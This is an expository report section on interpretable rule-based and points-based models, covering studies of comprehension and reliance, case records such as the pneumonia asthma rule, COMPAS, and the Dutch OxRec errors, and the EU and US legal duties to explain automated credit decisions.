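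Experts can also prefer longer explanations. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Kononenko in which medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred a method that showed a weight for every feature. In 2003, Gamberger and Lavrač added "supporting factors" to medical rules, meaning features that the rule did not need but that differed between the groups of patients. Medical experts found the rules more plausible with these factors.

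Familiarity with the subject may affect what size of model people find easiest to understand. In a 2011 experiment by Allahyari and Lavesson, 100 students judged trees and rule sets of different sizes. They found larger models more comprehensible when the data were about employment, which the researchers expected them to know something about, but smaller ones when the data were about contact lenses, which the researchers did not expect them to know about.

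None of these experiments directly tests minimal explanations against padded ones. The long mushroom rule is a different rule from the short one, not the short one with useless conditions added. Gamberger and Lavrač came closer, but their supporting factors carried real information about the patients. A direct test would show some readers the whole path behind one tree's decision and others only the conditions that guarantee the outcome, then ask both groups to predict similar cases. Izza and colleagues' concern that padding distracts physicians is reasonable, but these experiments neither confirm nor refute it. They do suggest that readers might prefer the padded version, so a survey of preferences would be a poor way to settle the question.

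Recent studies of how rules are presented have the same weakness when they rely on ratings. In *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025), participants saw the estimated risk for four patient profiles as raw rules, a radar chart of contributing factors and a list of factors. They rated the simplified displays as significantly more interpretable than the raw rules, and AI experts' ratings did not differ significantly from those of other people. The paper takes this as a sign that careful simplification does not make the content less accurate. Ratings cannot show that, because a reader who sees only a list of factors may be unable to tell whether it omits an important condition.

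Preferences also vary with profession. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, finance and risk professionals chose a plain rule in 57 per cent of assessments and a points-based form in 29 per cent. AI researchers chose the rule in 18 per cent and the points-based form in 72 per cent. A developer who picks the format that seems clearest to colleagues may therefore pick the one a bank's staff like less.

### Relying on the model

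Readable models are usually meant to improve decisions, but neither comprehension scores nor ratings measure whether they do. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review how researchers have tried to measure this. They distinguish trust, an attitude that people report, from reliance, which researchers observe in how people act on advice. Reliance is *appropriate* when people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Accepting incorrect advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance.

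Suppose a loan model makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are correct. Officer A accepts them all. Officer B rejects 18, including 8 of the 10 that are wrong:

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted | 100 | 82 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (overreliance) | 10 | 2 |
| Correct recommendations rejected (underreliance) | 0 | 10 |
| Correct final decisions | 90 | 88 |

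Officer A relies on the model more and makes more correct decisions, but shows no ability to tell good advice from bad. Officer B can tell them apart but is slightly less accurate overall. The bank may still prefer B if following the wrong recommendations would mostly have led to expensive defaults. An experiment that reports only agreement with the model, or only final accuracy, would miss this difference.

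The apartment experiments show that people can report more trust in a model without following it more closely. In the first, people who saw the simple transparent model reported more confidence in its predictions than people who saw the complex black box did, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. This difference did not recur in the second experiment. The more transparent version did not lead people to follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments in either experiment.

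In the third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a more sensitive measure called *weight of advice*:

$$\frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{model's prediction} - \text{first estimate}|}.$$

If someone first values an apartment at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000, they have moved halfway to the prediction, so the weight is 0.5. Again, there was no significant difference between the simple transparent model and the complex black box. People relied on the model too little for ordinary apartments, where they would have done better to accept its prediction than to adjust it. They relied on it too much for unusual apartments, and seeing the model's own weights corrected neither mistake.

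In the most relevant comparison for rule-based models, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman, in *What do we even know about interpretability?*, showed people one model either as a score or as a set of rules joined by OR. The two versions made the same decisions and differed only in notation, much like the two forms of the points-based loan score. People relied more on the score and made more serious errors with it. When the researchers replaced the score's whole-number weights with fractions, which made it look more complicated, people behaved much as they did with the rules.

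The two versions made identical decisions, so people should have relied on them equally. The extra reliance on the score must have come from its appearance, and any extra trust behind it was unwarranted by the standard of Jacovi and colleagues. The result also counts against the hope that an easier-to-use format will lead to better decisions, because the version with whole numbers did more harm than the one with fractions.

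*On Interpretability and Overreliance* (Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun, 2024), a related paper by the same three researchers, compared interpretable models with a black box, taking account of what people believed beforehand. The researchers found that interpretable models can cause overreliance, and that the amount varies between models that most people would call equally interpretable. They describe transparency alone as currently counterproductive for appropriate reliance.

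That conclusion may be too general. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) found that explanations sometimes reduce overreliance, although earlier studies had found that adding them to predictions did not. Among the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis analysed, measures meant to improve reliance had positive effects in seven, negative effects in five and no explicit effect in six. With results this mixed, a bank cannot infer from someone else's experiment that its own officers will use a readable model well.

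The bank would also have trouble finding an experiment on people like its officers, because 20 of those 22 studies used novices. *How Simple Can It Get?* recruited finance and risk professionals, but its comprehension and preference results do not show whether those professionals would reject a bad recommendation. Experienced officers might notice an odd application without the kind of warning that helped the apartment buyers. They might also skim a familiar-looking rule, as the machine-learning practitioners hurried through their task once they had tools to help them.

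## Records of readable models in actual use

Unlike volunteers in an online study, doctors and probation officers can harm people when they misread a model. A few cases are documented well enough to show what went wrong with readable models in this kind of work, who noticed, and whether reading the model helped.

A rule-based model such as the loan list can fail in four ways. Its *rules* may be bad, such as one that grants loans to people in arrears. The *data* behind the rules may be misleading, perhaps because the bank lost records of some defaults. The *software* may check the rules in the wrong order. Or the bank may *misuse* the output, for instance by applying a list learned from small loans to mortgages. An officer who reads the list on paper can see a bad rule, but usually has to look elsewhere for the other three faults.

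Some of the models in these cases are weighted sums, not IF-THEN rules. They are still relevant because people defend both on the grounds that anyone can inspect the model and work through it by hand.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one data set, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

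The project also trained a rule-based model, which was less accurate than the network but easy to read. One of its rules was "IF history of asthma THEN lower risk of death". *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an account from inside the project, reports that the rule surprised the team, who asked the doctors about it at the next meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger for pneumonia patients, but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general.

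The rule accurately described the records but was dangerous for the planned use. A hospital that relied on it to decide whom to treat at home would have withheld the care that was keeping patients with asthma alive. Testing the model on more patients from the same records would not have exposed the problem. The patients with asthma in that test would have received the same care, so a model that gave them a low risk would have scored better.

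The project team decided not to use the neural networks on patients. Caruana and colleagues write that the networks had "certainly" learned the asthma pattern too, though they inferred this from the shared data and did not test the networks for it. The team knew several ways to correct that one pattern but worried that the networks might contain similar patterns that nobody had found. For example, pregnant women might also have received especially intensive treatment. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight that someone could change by hand.

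Readability clearly helped here, though the IF-THEN form was not essential, since the negative weight would have revealed the same problem. It also helped that the rule contradicted common knowledge about asthma. If intensive care had only brought these patients' risk down to the average, the algorithm might have found no rule about asthma, and the model would have looked unremarkable. It would still have led hospitals to send home people who needed intensive care.

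Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. They used an additive model that shows the effect of each feature, and of some pairs of features, as a graph. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so the readable model was no less accurate than either. The graphs again showed a lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more intensive care.

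Correcting such a model takes medical judgement. If an editor sets the effect of asthma to zero, the model predicts the same risk for patients with asthma as for otherwise similar patients without it, although those with asthma are at much higher risk outside hospital. The editor can't get the right figure from the records, because few of these patients went without intensive treatment.

Some users would not want these patterns corrected. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) described a pneumonia model that had them as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how patients fare under the usual care, while a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what would happen without it. A rule that is accurate for the insurer's purpose can therefore lead the doctor to a fatal decision.

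### COMPAS and a list of four lines

American courts use COMPAS, a commercial score, to help judge how likely a defendant is to offend again. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, explain that it draws on up to 137 questionnaire items and that its maker keeps the full formula secret. The published documentation describes a weighted sum of the defendant's age, age at first arrest and several subscales. Many researchers would call such a formula readable, so COMPAS is opaque in large part because it is secret.

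The secrecy also makes the documentation hard to check. Rudin and colleagues looked for the lowest COMPAS scores at each age in data from Broward County, Florida. These should belong to people with no criminal history before their current arrest. If the formula were the weighted sum in the documentation, the lowest scores would fall on a straight line when plotted against age, but they followed a curve. The news organisation ProPublica had collected the data and concluded in 2016 that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Its analysis assumed a different relationship between age and score. Rudin and colleagues argue that this assumption invalidates its conclusion that race raised the scores even after allowing for criminal history and sex. They cannot confirm their own reconstruction, because only the company has the formula.

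Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used ProPublica's data to find out whether a readable model could do as well. Their program, CORELS, performs the kind of search that Rudin prefers to greedy methods, and proves that no list built from the same candidate rules has a better balance between training errors and length. It produced this list for predicting whether someone would reoffend within two years:

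1. IF age 18–20 AND male THEN yes
2. IF age 21–23 AND 2–3 prior offences THEN yes
3. IF more than 3 prior offences THEN yes
4. ELSE no

The lists that CORELS learned were about as accurate as COMPAS on these data. Anyone can read the list above, and since its first three rules all predict "yes", whichever one applies is enough to explain that prediction. A defence lawyer could object after reading one line that the list treats men and women differently, since it predicts that a 19-year-old man with no prior offences will reoffend, but not a woman of the same age with the same record. A lawyer whose client has a high COMPAS score can't see how COMPAS produced it.

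That comparison depends on the quality of the data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica's file for studying reoffending within two years contained too many reoffenders. ProPublica had correctly left out people who had not reoffended if it had observed them for less than two years, but it had kept reoffenders observed for equally short periods. The error added 998 people to a file that should have had 6,216, and raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent.

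Barenstein found that the correction had little effect on the accuracy of COMPAS. But it raised the accuracy of predicting that nobody would reoffend from 54.9 to 63.8 per cent, so the lead of COMPAS over this useless prediction shrank by roughly 9 percentage points. The short list may still match COMPAS on corrected data, but that would be less impressive than it first appeared.

Anyone could have found the error, because ProPublica had published its data and many studies had used it. Barenstein exposed the error about three years after the data became public, with a simple graph of the dates when defendants received their scores.

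Other problems remain after this correction. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, point out that such data record arrests, not crimes. Police patrol some areas more heavily than others, so two people who commit the same offence may not be equally likely to be arrested for it. The outcome is also missing for people who stay in jail, since they cannot be rearrested. If judges detained some defendants because of high COMPAS scores, the data would leave out people whom the score might have classified correctly. As in the asthma example, the decision changes the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

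The list also had an advantage over COMPAS because CORELS learned it from data from Broward County, where the researchers compared the two. Angelino and colleagues warn against using such lists to make policy, because the lists do not identify causes or weigh the harms of different errors. Their comparison is good evidence that COMPAS's secrecy and 137 inputs added little or no accuracy in that county, but it relied on past records and involved no judges using the list.

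How judges use a score can matter more than the formula. According to Bao and colleagues, Kentucky automatically releases some defendants whom a tool rates as low risk, but most places let judges decide, and many judges ignore the recommendations. The label "high-risk" also varies in meaning across tools, with predicted probabilities of re-arrest ranging from 10 to 42 per cent. A judge who understood every rule in a model could still misjudge a defendant by assuming that "high" means "more likely than not".

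Mistakes in the input can also make a readable score wrong. Rudin and colleagues mention documented cases in which incorrect criminal histories led to wrong COMPAS scores. They add that the same problem has occurred with transparent scores, and that in at least one case it led to the release of a dangerous person who committed a murder while on bail.

### A public formula that ran wrongly for seven years

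The Dutch probation service advises courts and prosecutors about suspects and offenders. Since 2018 it has used OxRec, a tool from Oxford University that estimates the risk of reoffending within two years from 13 features, such as age, sex and drug use. OxRec is a weighted sum, not a set of rules, and researchers published its formulas and weights. In January 2026, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid reported in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms") that the service's software had never run OxRec correctly.

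The inspectorate examined the program code, its version history and its design documents, and found three faults that had been there from the start:

- The software used the prisoners' formula for people who were not in prison, and the other formula for prisoners.
- It treated people who had spent less than six months in prison as if they had not been there at all.
- It gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 in the formula for general reoffending, instead of the published 0.571.

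For people with short prison terms, the first two errors cancelled out. The software put them in the wrong group, but because the groups' formulas were swapped, it still used the right formula for them. Fixing only the swap would have given these people the wrong formula.

The probation service had also changed the model without retraining it. The original model used migration background as a feature, and to avoid treating people differently by ethnicity, the service gave everyone 30.75 per cent of that feature's weight, because 30.75 per cent of the Swedish prisoners whose data had produced the formula had a migration background. The software also assumed that nobody had a severe mental illness, and staff couldn't enter one even when they knew about it, so people with such an illness received scores that were too low.

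To estimate the combined effect of these problems, the inspectorate simulated possible combinations of answers and compared the results with those of the intended model. For general reoffending, about 21 per cent of the combinations ended up in the wrong risk category, two-thirds of them in one that was too low. For violent reoffending, about 6 per cent ended up in the wrong category. Because the inputs were simulated, the percentages may have been different for the people the service actually assessed.

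The tool would have had problems even with correct software. The Swedish data dated from 2001 to 2009 and covered only prisoners, while the Dutch service also assessed suspects and people with other sentences. Eleven of the 13 features had different definitions in the two countries. In the original data, for example, "employed" meant at least four hours of paid work a month, but the Dutch version also counted voluntary work and caring for children. The tool's AUC was 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in a Dutch validation study. The developers lowered everyone's risk estimates to suit the Dutch population, but kept the Swedish weights.

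Publication allowed outsiders to criticise the choice of features. In 2020, Gijs van Dijck, a professor writing in a Dutch law journal, objected that the score for a person's neighbourhood could stand in for ethnicity. He had no power to change the model, and the probation service and the responsible minister rejected his criticism. The service took no steps to measure or reduce possible discrimination. Nearly six years later, the inspectorate's report agreed that the neighbourhood score was a likely proxy for race or nationality, and said the same about income level.

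People who used OxRec every day knew less about it than van Dijck could learn from the literature. Their software did not show the weights, so they couldn't tell which answers had contributed most to a high score. Even so, a training podcast told them their own judgement was about as reliable as tossing a coin. It also suggested they might adjust their judgement if the score was only a point or two below the next category.

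In 2023 and 2024, staff used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year, and their final judgement agreed with it in 78 per cent of cases. This doesn't prove overreliance, since staff could have reached the same judgements without the tool. But some of the five employees interviewed by the inspectorate said they gave the tool as much weight as their own assessment, had less to think through when using it, and sometimes let it settle doubtful cases.

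Anyone with the published formula and one person's answers could have calculated the intended score by hand and compared it with the score on the screen. Every prediction in the simulation had some error, although many were tiny, so a few careful checks would probably have revealed the problem. A readable formula makes this check easy but doesn't ensure that anyone is responsible for it. The inspectorate found that the service had no clear policy for validating or maintaining its algorithms.

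The service corrected the swapped formulas in autumn 2025 and stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026. In *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering*, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (2026) announced that staff would meanwhile rely on structured professional judgement and check one another's advice. The service intends to bring the tool back after a full check of the software.

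### Scores that staff can add up

The same probation service uses three other tools, STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. Each answer earns a whole number of points, and the total determines the risk category. Unlike OxRec, the software shows staff the points, so they can see which answers added most to the total. The inspectorate found no faults in how the software calculated the three scores.

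It is unclear whether the visible points helped. They could let an employee notice a total that did not add up, but the report does not mention any errors that staff had caught, and whole-number points are also easier to program than two formulas with decimal weights. The software also did not combine the results into a single score, which the manuals require when staff use several of the tools together. Staff might therefore combine them incorrectly themselves.

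Of the three tools, only STATIC-99R had been through a validation study in the Netherlands. It achieved an AUC of 0.74, but on data from 1995 to 2002 about prisoners and people in care institutions. The study did not check whether the risk categories matched actual rates of reoffending. So the employees could see exactly how each man got his score, but they had no good evidence that the scores were accurate for the men they were assessing.

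The categories can also mislead because the two tools define "high" risk differently. A man is "high" risk on STATIC-99R if his estimated probability of reoffending is at least 19.6 per cent. On OxRec, "high" starts at 50 per cent for general reoffending and 30 per cent for violent reoffending. The software gives no percentages for STATIC-99R, so someone who sees "high" on both may think the risks are similar.

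A fourth points-based tool, SCIL, comes closest in these records to a success without incident. It has 14 questions, and a total below 20 suggests that the person may have a mild intellectual disability. According to the probation service, this helps staff adapt their interviews, for example by asking shorter and more concrete questions. Its developers had validated it in a Dutch population. The records contain no known failure of SCIL, but the inspectorate only listed it and did not investigate it further. A wrong result would usually do less harm than a wrong risk score, because SCIL is meant to change how staff talk to someone.

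### Which faults reading exposed

| Fault | Source | Who found it | Did reading the model expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma lowers the predicted risk of death | Data, given the planned use | The project team, with an explanation from doctors | Yes |
| ProPublica's file has too many reoffenders | Data | Barenstein, from a graph of dates | No |
| OxRec's neighbourhood score may stand in for ethnicity | Rules | Van Dijck | Yes |
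| OxRec's two formulas are swapped | Software | The inspectorate, from the program code | No, but the published formula showed what was correct |
| Training encourages staff to defer to OxRec | Use | The inspectorate, from training material and interviews | No |

Reading a model worked best when the fault appeared in the model itself and the reader knew the subject well enough to recognise it. The asthma rule is the only case here in which reading a model exposed a problem with its data, and it did so because the problem had produced an absurd rule. The extra reoffenders in ProPublica's file produced no such rule, because "more than 3 prior offences" is a sensible reason to predict reoffending whether the true rate is 36 or 45 per cent.

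The benefit of a readable model also depends on who reads it and when. The pneumonia team examined its rules before any patient depended on them, and could ask doctors who understood both the disease and how hospitals treated it. Van Dijck criticised OxRec two years after it came into use, when the organisation had a working system to defend. The probation officers, who knew the people they were assessing, never saw the weights. A hospital or bank that wants to benefit from a readable model therefore needs to give informed people time to read it before deployment and the authority to stop the deployment.

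### Comparisons that nobody made

None of these cases includes a similar organisation that used an opaque model for the same decisions. The pneumonia project gave up the higher accuracy of a neural network to avoid hidden dangers. The network might have identified more patients who needed a hospital bed, or it might have sent others home because of a pattern that nobody had noticed. Since the project did not try both models on patients, we can't tell from the record which would have saved more lives.

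How much harm OxRec did is also unknown. The ministry says that nobody can now establish whether correct scores would have changed probation officers' advice, let alone courts' decisions. The case also does not show that an opaque model would have been safer, because a programmer can connect two neural networks to the wrong groups as easily as two formulas.

Published cases are also unrepresentative. The asthma rule became well known because it was startling, and inspectors look for tools that may be causing harm. A clinic that reads its rule list, finds nothing strange and gets good results has little reason to write a report. These cases therefore cannot show what proportion of readable models fail, or how often reading one prevents a failure.

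A count of known errors would also be unfair to readable models because their errors are easier to prove. Because the correct value was public, the inspectorate could prove that OxRec's weight for drug problems was wrong. Rudin and colleagues found many defendants in Broward County with long criminal histories and surprisingly low COMPAS scores, but without the formula they could not tell whether those scores were mistakes.

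## What the law requires when a high-risk decision must be explained

The European Union and the United States both give a refused loan applicant the right to an explanation of their own case. A bank that only publishes its four-line loan list risks failing to meet this requirement, because a copy of the model may not explain why that applicant was refused.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract. A company called Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her credit automatically and found it insufficient. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, guarantees this information to people subject to significant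 automated decisions.

Dun & Bradstreet replied that its method was a trade secret. It had told CK her score and said it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight. These details suggested that her credit was very good, but the actual assessment had led to the refusal. An Austrian court ruled against the company in 2019, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that CK had already received enough information.

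CK challenged that decision, and the Vienna Administrative Court asked an expert what the company had to tell her. The expert in effect wanted the company to give her a readable model with worked examples. The expert's list included her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company should also give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

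The Vienna court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which set a different standard. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A company can't meet this duty just by sending "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. But the company must still explain its system, even if the system is complex.

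The explanation has to show the person which of their data the company used and how, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how much the result would have changed with different data. Such a statement is close to a contrastive explanation.

The court derived this standard from people's right to contest a fully automated decision, because they can't contest one effectively unless they understand the reasons for it. Trade secrets don't cancel the right to an explanation. A company that wants to protect one must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

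The judgment leaves open whether a short, readable list would be enough of an explanation. The loan list is hardly a complex formula, and a bank could argue that anyone can apply its four lines to their own case. But people in experiments often failed to find a change that would reverse a small model's prediction, even when they could see the model. A bank would be safer if it also told applicants which facts led to the refusal and what would have changed the decision.

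The words "actually applied" also matter for published models. The Dutch probation service's software departed from OxRec's published formula for seven years, so a copy of that formula would have wrongly described how the software calculated anyone's score.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act imposes further duties on *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, such as credit scoring. Other systems are high-risk because they are part of products that need safety approval, such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system, from the *deployer*, such as a bank, which uses it.

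*Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The Act does not define "interpret" in this article or in its list of definitions, so it does not settle researchers' disagreement about interpretability.

The instructions that Article 13 requires suggest a practical meaning of "interpret". They must include the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, any foreseeable circumstances in which it may cause harm and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. A loan officer who knows that 90 per cent of applicants with a certain score repaid their loans can usefully interpret that score without seeing any rules. The rules alone would not give the officer that figure. Article 13 therefore does not appear to require a readable model,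 and a provider that supplied one would still have to supply the instructions. The Commission must issue guidelines on applying this part of the Act, and these may clarify what "interpret" means.

*Article 86*, in the same Commission text, entitles the person affected to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer must provide these, so a refused loan applicant would ask the bank, not the company that built its model. The GDPR right applies to decisions made solely by automated means, whereas Article 86 also covers decisions by a loan officer who relies on a system's output. A recital, or explanatory note, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* describes decisions based "mainly" on that output.

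Article 86 covers only some of the uses in Annex III. A decision tree for diagnosing heart disease would normally be high-risk because it is a medical device, so Article 86 would not entitle the patient to an explanation of the diagnosis.

*The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), written by the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center for Austria's social affairs ministry, offers companies guidance on answering requests for an explanation. They should give the main reasons for the decision, the weight of each criterion, the person's data and a rough account of how the system works. They should also say whether the system's contribution to the decision was low, medium or high. According to the guidance, they don't need to disclose the code.

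This advice suits a points-based score better than a decision list. A bank that uses a score can say that arrears lower it by 4 points, but arrears have no weight in the loan list. They lead to a refusal whatever else is true, so calling them "very important" would understate their effect.

The guidance also warns that it is hard to distinguish AI systems from simple algorithms. A bank's list of rules may still count as AI under the Act, because a 2026 amendment includes expert and knowledge-based systems in its classification of AI technologies. The GDPR right doesn't depend on whether the rules count as AI, since it covers automated decisions of any kind.

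### When the duties apply

That amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the application of Article 13 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of the product they belong to.

The starting date of Article 86 is less clear. The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter it belongs to, so artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the date as 2 August 2026. But the right depends on the system being high-risk, and the article that defines high-risk systems will not apply to Annex III until December 2027. An applicant refused a loan in December 2026 may therefore have a right to an explanation that they cannot yet use.

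Some applicants may never get an explanation under Article 86, because the Act will cover a high-risk system already in use before the deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private bank that adopts the loan list now and never significantly changes its design might never have to explain a decision under Article 86, though the GDPR would still apply to its fully automated refusals. The GDPR may also change, since the EU was still negotiating proposed amendments to it after the Omnibus became law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

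Enforcement is another weakness. The Austrian guidance found no direct penalty for breaching Article 86, whereas breaching the GDPR right can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. *The Right to Explanation* (2025), a law article, also criticises Article 86 on enforceability and accountability. The Omnibus has since told national governments to set penalties for "any infringement" of the Act, which may close this gap.

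### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law is narrower. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must disclose its principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation does not require a particular number of reasons. The duty can arise even in an informal conversation. In one CFPB example, a lender has refused credit if it tells someone it would not approve a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy.

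The reasons must be specific. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, explains that a lender may not simply cite its internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. So a bank that uses the points-based score can't just tell an applicant, "You got 5 points and needed 6," even though that is how the model reached its decision. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. For example, it may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

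The CFPB provides a sample form on which lenders can tick reasons such as "credit application incomplete". In a circular, the CFPB (2023) advised that lenders may not rely on this checklist if the reasons on it are not the real ones. The bureau has since withdrawn much of its guidance, including an earlier circular on complex algorithms in May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). Withdrawing guidance does not repeal the regulation, so lenders must still give specific reasons.

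### Four ways to explain one refusal

The loan list's default rule refuses the applicant who has no arrears and no income. The table gives one interpretation of how well four possible explanations of that refusal would meet the legal requirements if the decision were fully automated. No court has ruled on such a case.

| What the bank sends | US credit rules | GDPR after the 2025 judgment |
|---|---|---|
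| The rule that fired: "ELSE refuse" | Fails: gives no specific reason | Fails: does not show which data counted |
| The whole list | Probably fails: the applicant has to work out the reason | Undecided |
| The minimal sufficient explanation: "no income" | Probably passes | Helpful, but omits that the bank also checked for arrears |
| "With an income, you would have got the loan" | Probably passes, and says more than necessary | Closest to what the court suggested |

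The rule that fired does better when it has conditions. If the applicant has arrears as well as no income, the first rule fires and the bank can give "arrears" as its reason. But another bank might use this list:

1. IF no income THEN refuse
2. IF arrears THEN refuse
3. ELSE grant

The second list makes the same decisions as the original, but this applicant's refusal comes from the rule about income. A bank using one list could truthfully give a different reason from a bank using the other, because the law concerns how the bank actually reached its decision. The minimal sufficient explanations, "arrears" and "no income", are the same for both lists.

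A legally adequate reason may also not be a sufficient explanation. Suppose an applicant for the points-based score has an income and savings, but also arrears, no home and no long employment. The total is 3 + 2 = 5 points, one too few. The applicant lost 4 points for arrears and 1 for each of the other two shortcomings, so an American lender could reasonably name arrears as the principal reason. But only all three shortcomings together guarantee a refusal, since someone with arrears who meets every other condition gets 7 points. The applicant could get the loan by correcting any one of the three, but might not realise this from a notice that mentions only arrears.

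European law may sometimes require more than a minimal explanation. The original loan tree tests home ownership for every applicant, which a logical explanation leaves out as redundant. But the Court of Justice wants people to know which of their data a company used, partly so they can check whether it was allowed to use them. An applicant might object to the bank processing information about their home even though it didn't affect the decision.

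### A lawful explanation of a bad model

The two kinds of explanation differ in these ways because they have different purposes. A sufficient explanation helps someone who wants to know how the model behaves, while a legal explanation is meant to help one person understand a decision and, in Europe, contest it. The legal explanation has to be true and intelligible to that person, but it doesn't have to show that the decision was good.

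Suppose a bank mistakenly swaps "grant" and "refuse" throughout the loan list. It could then write to a rejected applicant, "We refused you because you have an income and no arrears. If you had been in arrears, you would have got the loan." The letter is accurate and easy to understand, and the applicant can learn from it which data affected the decision and what change would have reversed it. The applicant would have strong grounds for a complaint, yet the letter might well satisfy the duty to explain, so the bank's compliance would not be evidence that its model deserved trust.

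The instructions required by Article 13 are more useful for judging a model, because they must include its tested accuracy. But a provider can meet that requirement by reporting poor accuracy, so a bank deciding whether to rely on the model still has to look at the figures.
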